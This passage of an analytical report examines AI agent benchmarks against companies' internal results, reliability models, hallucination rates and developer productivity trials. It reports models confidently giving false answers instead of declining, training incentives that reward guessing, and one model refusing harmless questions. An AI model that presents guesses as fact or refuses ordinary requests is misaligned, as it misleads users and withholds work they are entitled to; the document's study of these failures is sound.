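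Agents do worst when nobody can specify the task in advance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions. Agents got six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the researchers who ran the test also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and concluded that the agents lacked the judgment for such work.

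### Naam's comparison

Naam published his comparison on November 21, three days after OpenAI's report. For the benchmarks, he converts ECI scores into METR time horizons, which extends METR's chart to models that METR can't measure well. For the company results, he estimates the task length at which the internal success rate would be 80%. He then divides the benchmark figure by the company figure.

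| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI converted to METR horizons, matched by model | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI converted to METR horizons, best model of September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row corresponds to a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes at Google.

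The arithmetic behind Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is sound, even though the success rate on tasks of two to four hours is 46%. If the 46% applies to a task of 2.8 hours and the 35% to one of 5.7 hours (the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale), METR's S-shaped curve through those points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The 80% horizon is so short because success falls only gradually as OpenAI's tasks get longer, which means the curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

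This also makes the 80% figure sensitive to small changes in the results. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed. Including data on shorter tasks would make the estimate more stable.

Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, and he credits METR with trying to fix this. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor called the open-ended tasks in the November round by Kinniment and colleagues a welcome change and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

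### How large the gap is

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections that matter to the size of the gap: that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some tasks may be impossible.

The choice of the ECI matters because the benchmark side of the comparison is a projection. METR doesn't trust its task suite above 16 hours even at a 50% success rate, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far beyond that. On the recent trend, the best ECI score would have been about 166 by September 1, 16 points above GPT-5's. At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the best model's 50% horizon would be about 21 hours, up from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be just under 4 hours if the success curve had a slope of 0.8, as in the earlier examples.

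Naam's projection is about seven times longer than that. He may have good reasons for a steeper conversion, since METR's estimates rose quickly in early 2026. But the ratio of 133 then combines two errors, one in how forecasters extend METR's chart and one in how well METR's tasks represent real work. Naam is mainly criticizing the forecasts, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor close to 133.

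*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks in a crucial range of lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its failures on longer tasks pulled the fitted curve down, giving it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

The best model of September may also have come from another company, so the ratios matched by model, which are about a quarter as large, are fairer. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's staff get better results than OpenAI's. Naam calls Anthropic "irresponsible" for publishing no comparable data and for its redactions to METR's assessment.

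Real assignments can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a mistaken request or an idea that doesn't work. Such failures have a large effect at an 80% threshold. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of human code that their projects had accepted, so people would have no 80% horizon by that standard. If one in five of the tasks at OpenAI was impossible to finish unaided, the agents' 80% horizon in October would have been about 44 minutes on the remaining tasks, instead of 16.

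The largest correction could come from differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate task length. METR mostly times newcomers, who were 5 to 18 times slower than insiders in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues. OpenAI bases its bands on estimates of human effort. If those estimates describe someone who already knows OpenAI's systems, a two-hour task at OpenAI could be a ten-hour task or longer on METR's scale. That would reduce the factor of 33 to somewhere between 2 and 7.

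Some corrections would widen the gap instead. METR times tasks using only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler calculates that including the failed ones would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Comparing results at 50% success avoids most of the extrapolation. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's October figures. OpenAI had newer models by October, so the gap for the same model was probably larger. One would expect a gap of roughly five to ten times from METR's maintainer study and from the difference between newcomers and insiders.

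### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap between benchmark scores and results inside companies would only delay the forecasts. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even if their time horizons were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do weeks of software work. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or just under two years.

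Naam's more serious claim is therefore that the gap keeps growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or the extended METR chart predicted. The two bands that OpenAI published for March and October show something similar, but only at the higher threshold. Fitted in the same way as before, they give these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
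|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On METR's trend, time horizons would grow roughly threefold in seven months. OpenAI's internal results nearly matched that growth at 50% success but fell far behind it at 80%. The 80% figures are more sensitive to small differences in the results, however. With the small change from 35% to 32% on longer tasks, the 80% horizon would have grown 2.2-fold. If the slow growth at 80% is real, it suggests that agents are improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

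OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. For example, if half of the agents' tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, their average success rate at the August-to-October rates would be 52%. If staff came to trust the agents more and made three-quarters of the tasks serving code, the average would drop to 38.5% without the agents getting any worse. Staff could also learn which tasks agents fail at and stop assigning them, which would make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI could separate these effects by rerunning a fixed sample of old assignments with each new model.

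## Reliability and false answers

OpenAI's internal figures suggested that agents were improving at hard tasks faster than they were becoming dependable on easy ones. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task, and an average score can hide it. If an agent always fails the same 10% of its tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if it fails 10% at random, someone has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but still be unfit to work without review.

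### How small error rates add up

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Over 100 steps, these chances fall to 0.6% and 37%.

Small error rates greatly reduce the chance of completing a long task, but small improvements in reliability also help more than they appear to. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time. If it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would finish 60% of the time.

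Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this reasoning into a model of METR's data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

where t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only about one-seventieth of it.

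In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a newer analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate is constant when the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls over time when k is lower. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6.

The table applies both versions to an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success.

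| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The revised model, a Weibull curve, is much more pessimistic about tasks that need 99% success. Ord notes that METR's curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, and it fits the data slightly better. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so nobody really knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability.

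### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR first estimated GPT-5.2's 50% horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes and its 80% horizon at 55 minutes, which is 14% as long. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The mistake had made every curve too shallow, lowering the 80% horizons and raising the 50% horizons of strong models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October.

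| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

All six ratios are below the 32% that a constant failure rate would give. At METR's latest doubling time of 129 days, they mean that the 80% horizon reaches a given length 9 to 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

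The 10% ratio for Opus 4.6 is probably too low, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten its curve. In METR's March note, removing those failures nearly doubled the 80% horizon to just over two hours. METR also tried fitting every model's curve with the same slope, which would give all models the same ratio. The shared-slope version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative. After a further correction for errors in the task lengths, it gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 19%. The differences between models in the table may therefore be mostly noise.

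### Inconsistent, or unable

Agents succeed every time at some tasks of a given length and never at others, so a short 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is erratic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the results were all the same in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

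Zhao also cites a fit to METR's records in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, METR's curves would imply a factor of seven or eight, so agents are considerably more consistent on a given task than their 80% horizons suggest.

The same mixture of easy and hard tasks undermines Ord's newer conclusion. Zhao proves that a horizon curve can appear to show a falling failure rate even when the rate for each task is constant or rising. The hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate falls. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

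Repeated runs provide more information, but they still can't show whether the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar question with two open models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps may therefore overestimate success on longer tasks, at least for tasks like this one.

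### The Princeton study

Rabanser's team at Princeton, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, tool failures and changed data formats.
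- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA requires web research and file handling, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Over that period accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

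Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But they became only slightly better at repeating their successes, and on GAIA their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Most handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions still made many perform worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

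The slow overall improvement depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. They wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy, so they score the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five scores 0.36, the same as one that succeeds in four out of five. An agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1. If a new model succeeds in three runs out of five on a task that earlier models always failed, most users would call that progress, but the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04.

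The combined score also gives weight to taking the same steps each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a customer. Some of the robustness measures were already near their maximum. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It is good evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically make behavior repeatable, but weaker evidence that users see failures as often as they did two years ago.

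### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the chance of answering a question and all its variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this score, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%.

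If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. These visual errors are a bigger problem for a robot or an agent that designs rings than for an agent that writes code.

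Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday requests. Individual testers working without tools also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original questions right, and they did not have to answer 16 times in a row.

The results for older models show how quickly the strict score has moved. The table compares pairs of models from the same company.

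| Models compared | Errors on a single try | Failures on the strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | 12.8% → 2.2% | 45.8% → 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 50.3% → 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 18.7% → 8.8% | 52.7% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 16.2% → 12.9% | 55.3% → 43.2% |

Both kinds of failure fell about sixfold within five months between the two OpenAI models, and by similar factors for Fable and Gemini Flash. Opus improved less on the strict score, partly because Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions. The selection of questions probably hurt the older models more, since GPT-5.5 and other models of that generation were on the panel, so the true improvement may be smaller. Still, there is little sign here that consistency is failing to improve as accuracy rises.

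### How a test can count guesses

A hallucination is a false statement that a model gives as fact. It differs from other errors because the model could have declined to answer. The main index of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly.

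The table works out roughly what two of the 2025 results mean for every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |

Haiku gave far fewer correct answers but scored higher, because it usually declined to answer when it couldn't answer correctly. The rate differs from the share of a model's answers that were false, which was about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku.

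A model that answers more questions correctly can still have a higher rate of false answers, because the rate counts only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 35 of the other 70, for a rate of 50%. Its successor answers 60 correctly and gives false answers to 24 of the other 40. The rate has risen to 60%, although the number of false answers has fallen by almost a third. The rate may also rise because the remaining questions are ones on which the model has partial information and is overconfident.

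In the fall of 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Greater knowledge can't explain so wide a gap between Astra and Argon. If Argon answered 40% of questions correctly, it would answer 4% of the rest falsely, or about 2.4 per 100 questions. Astra would have to answer 96% correctly to give as few false answers. Most of the gap must come from how often each model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Guessing less doesn't make Argon more reliable in general, since it came seventh on the strict score of *Humanity's First Exam*, where Astra came first.

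### Why training may reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation for false answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Pre-training works well for grammar and often-repeated facts, but a model can't use patterns to work out the birthday of a person whom the training text mentions once, and it produces a plausible date anyway.

Later training could correct this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of each of 100 answers, guessing earns about 20 points and declining earns none, so a developer who trains or selects models by such scores will favor the ones that guess. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, as on the AA-Omniscience index, the same guesses would lose about 60 points overall, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was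 more than 50% sure. A penalty of nine points would raise that threshold to 90%.

This account fits the large differences between models, because companies can choose what to reward. A rate of 4% also suggests that language models can avoid frequent guessing. But Google hasn't said publicly why Argon's rate is low, so the rate doesn't confirm the explanation. Discouraging guesses may also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. A model assisting a mathematician has to try ideas that probably won't work, and this is harmful only when it presents them as established.

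### A slower trend or a delay

If reliability were on a slower trend, the 80% horizon should grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found almost no difference, with doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Later estimates also show similar growth over a long enough interval. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold. Over the shorter interval from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, they grew 2.4-fold and 1.4-fold, which might have suggested that reliability was falling behind. The slow growth at 80% in OpenAI's internal figures also rests on two dates, so it could be misleading in the same way.

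The evidence fits an 80% horizon that trails the 50% horizon by roughly a year better than one that follows a separate, slower trend. The delay would be longer at higher success rates. If horizons double every 129 days, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about 2.2 years under a constant failure rate, and by about 3.6 years with k at 0.6. METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend but hasn't measured a 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable.

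The case for a real lag is stronger for models' ability to recognize their own mistakes. The Princeton team found no clear improvement in this on GAIA, and some of the most capable models still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer. In AI research, automated tests can catch faulty code but are much less likely to catch a confident misreading of an experiment.

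## Trials of AI tools with software developers

When an AI's work is unreliable, someone has to check and repair it, which can take more time than the AI saved. Experiments with software developers measure the net effect. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Later evidence suggests that newer tools save such programmers time. Nobody has reliably measured how much, partly because a growing share of them don't want to work without AI.

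### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one, which gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes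 reviewers asked for.

The developers wrote their lists before the coin flips, so they couldn't look more productive with AI just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The table applies the average results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
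| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

Before any adjustment, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average. Those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and correcting for this reduces the figure to 19%. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the true effect could have been very small.

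The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, so they largely knew which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and they hardly changed their view after using it throughout the study.

### Why AI slowed them down

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it should have slowed them only if they misjudged when it would help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged five likely, including this over-optimism, found evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten.

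The other four likely causes concern the developers and their code:

- The developers already knew their projects well, which left AI less to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced.
- The projects were large and complex, and the AI sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before starting again by hand.
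- Much of what the developers knew was not written down anywhere, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and sitting idle. Some said working this way took less effort. That may be why they thought they had been faster, though the trial didn't test this.

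Becker and colleagues found evidence against some obvious objections, including that the developers used outdated models or used AI when it was forbidden. But they call their analysis of causes speculative, and comparisons between subgroups are very uncertain because the study had only 16 developers.

Willison suspected a learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools, and that over 90% of METR's developers had already used language models. He added that heavy AI users might get worse at working without AI, which would make it look more helpful in a trial. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Skills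 that take hundreds of hours to learn could still matter. One fast developer is too little evidence to settle the question.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones.

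Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% is more suggestive, since a rough calculation from the two intervals indicates that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. However, only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they no longer submitted a fair sample of their work.

METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown, mainly because of selection effects. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part.

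This shrinks the result. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40.

| Tasks withheld | Average minutes with AI on the rest | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 27% |
| Two of the four that AI helps most | 81 | 19% |
| All four that AI helps most | 95 | 5% |

Suppose a better model cuts those four tasks to 20 minutes each. The true saving rises from 27% to 35%. But if the developer used to withhold two of the four tasks and now withholds all of them, the measured saving drops from 19% to 5%. A series of such trials could therefore show a shrinking benefit from AI while the true benefit was growing.

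TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, roughly estimated how much the missing tasks and developers could have changed the result. Across all of METR's data, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and resembled the ones AI had helped most, the overall reduction would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor AI and doesn't offer this figure as a best guess. It isn't an upper limit, since AI may have helped more with the missing tasks than with any in the data.

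Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. Developers whom AI helps most lose the most time by working without it, so a lower fee is most likely to deter them. The change also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Agents also made time savings harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer might spend 5 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on another job, and then 15 minutes checking the agent's work. The task would take 60 minutes by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the result is either a 20% slowdown or a 60% time saving, depending on which time the developer reports.

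Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always equivalent.

METR concluded, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. An increase is believable because most of the known biases make AI's benefit look smaller, but the trial gives little idea of how large the increase is.

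### Other experiments

Most other controlled studies, including several with much weaker tools, found that AI helped. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, took 56% less time. The task was short, self-contained and probably similar to many examples in the model's training data.

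In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, which was to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code using the company's internal tools. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for experience and hours spent coding, the estimated reduction in time was 21%, but the confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

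*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Among the 4,867 developers, those who adopted it completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague reviews) a week.

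The pooled figure combines noisy estimates of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, of which only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after large layoffs. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%. Keeping a group away from AI was already difficult in April 2023, when Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers without Copilot had started asking for it.

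The table sets these studies beside METR's two trials.

| Study | AI tools | Work | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot suggestions | Simple set task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot suggestions | Ordinary company work | 26% more pull requests (6% to 46% more) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's code suggestions and short prompts | Set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) |
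| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Own tasks in familiar code | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR follow-up | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Own tasks, with some withheld | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

The results of the company experiments and Google's trial are closer than they seem, because 26% more output in the same time means about 21% less time per unit. But pull request counts can rise just because developers split their work into smaller pieces. The 26% also applies only to developers who adopted Copilot. Across everyone who got early access at Microsoft and Accenture, the gain during the first months was about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

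### Experience, codebase and tools

The developers and the code are more likely than the tools to explain why METR's first result was so much worse than the others. METR's developers were experts in old, complicated projects, whereas Google's engineers were working in code they didn't know. Weaker tools can't be the reason, since METR's developers had far stronger models than the Copilot of 2022.

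Evidence on how developers' experience affects their gains from AI is mostly consistent but weak. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% for those with longer service, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more from AI, but their result was far from significant (p = 0.71). Senior engineers were faster at the task in both groups, but this does not show whether AI helped them more.

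METR's follow-up fits the codebase explanation less well. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more if the explanation were right. But their measured time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The confidence intervals overlap and developers in both groups withheld tasks, so this doesn't refute the explanation, though it is a reason not to treat it as settled.

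The generation of tools probably matters more for results since then. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the earlier productivity studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions, rather than agents. This isn't entirely true of METR's 2025 trial, because the tool it used, Cursor, already had an agent mode. Still, models from early 2025 needed much closer supervision than later ones.

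There is less experimental evidence on the newer agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a field study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which followed Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a similar Copilot tool. Developers who adopted the tools had a sustained rise in merged pull requests, which are code changes that reviewers have accepted. This is an association, and the tools may not have caused it, because developers who expect to write a lot of code may be the keenest to adopt an agent. More pull requests also require more reviewing, which Chen and Stratton identify as a bottleneck in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026).

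METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a small trial from late 2026, compared two AI models so that no one had to work without AI. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

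Every participant had the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so a 1.8-fold difference is large. But the trial was a pilot on one task, with a clear numerical goal that suits AI. The method can also turn a small gain in results into a large gain in time. If the Opus group had made most of its progress by the fifth hour, a slightly better result would be enough to save several hours. And because every participant used AI, the trial doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

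### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people who will work without AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would work without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

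AI can speed up work more than it raises the value of the output, because it makes some low-priority jobs quick enough to be worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Suppose someone works 40 hours with AI. In 30 of them they do core work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and in the other 10 they make dashboards that would have taken 75. They have done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, a threefold speed-up. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 11 hours of core work, the value of the week's output has risen only 1.4-fold.

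Respondents may also have misjudged the value. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

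The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Such answers suggest that people sincerely believe in the benefit, but the developers in the 2025 trial also sincerely believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce a claim of 2 times to about 1.3 times. But there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same size, or to be the same for value as for speed.

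That uncertainty also weakens the survey as evidence about the pace of progress. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor at each date, the growth between the dates would still be correct. But the factor may have differed, because respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later and were predicting the 2027 figure.

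### How to cite the 2025 result now

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee faster work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on coding tests, but tools built on models of its generation slowed experts down on their own projects. The trial also remains the best reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much AI helps them, because it compared those estimates with measured times for the same people. That applies equally to estimates from staff at AI companies.

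The trial is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, or about programmers who are new to a project. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to either when they published it, and said that better models might soon speed up the same developers. A single trial also cannot show that progress was slowing. Anyone who cites the 19% result as a sign of slowing AI progress should also cite the follow-up, whose results, though flawed, moved in the opposite direction.

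## From faster coding to faster AI research

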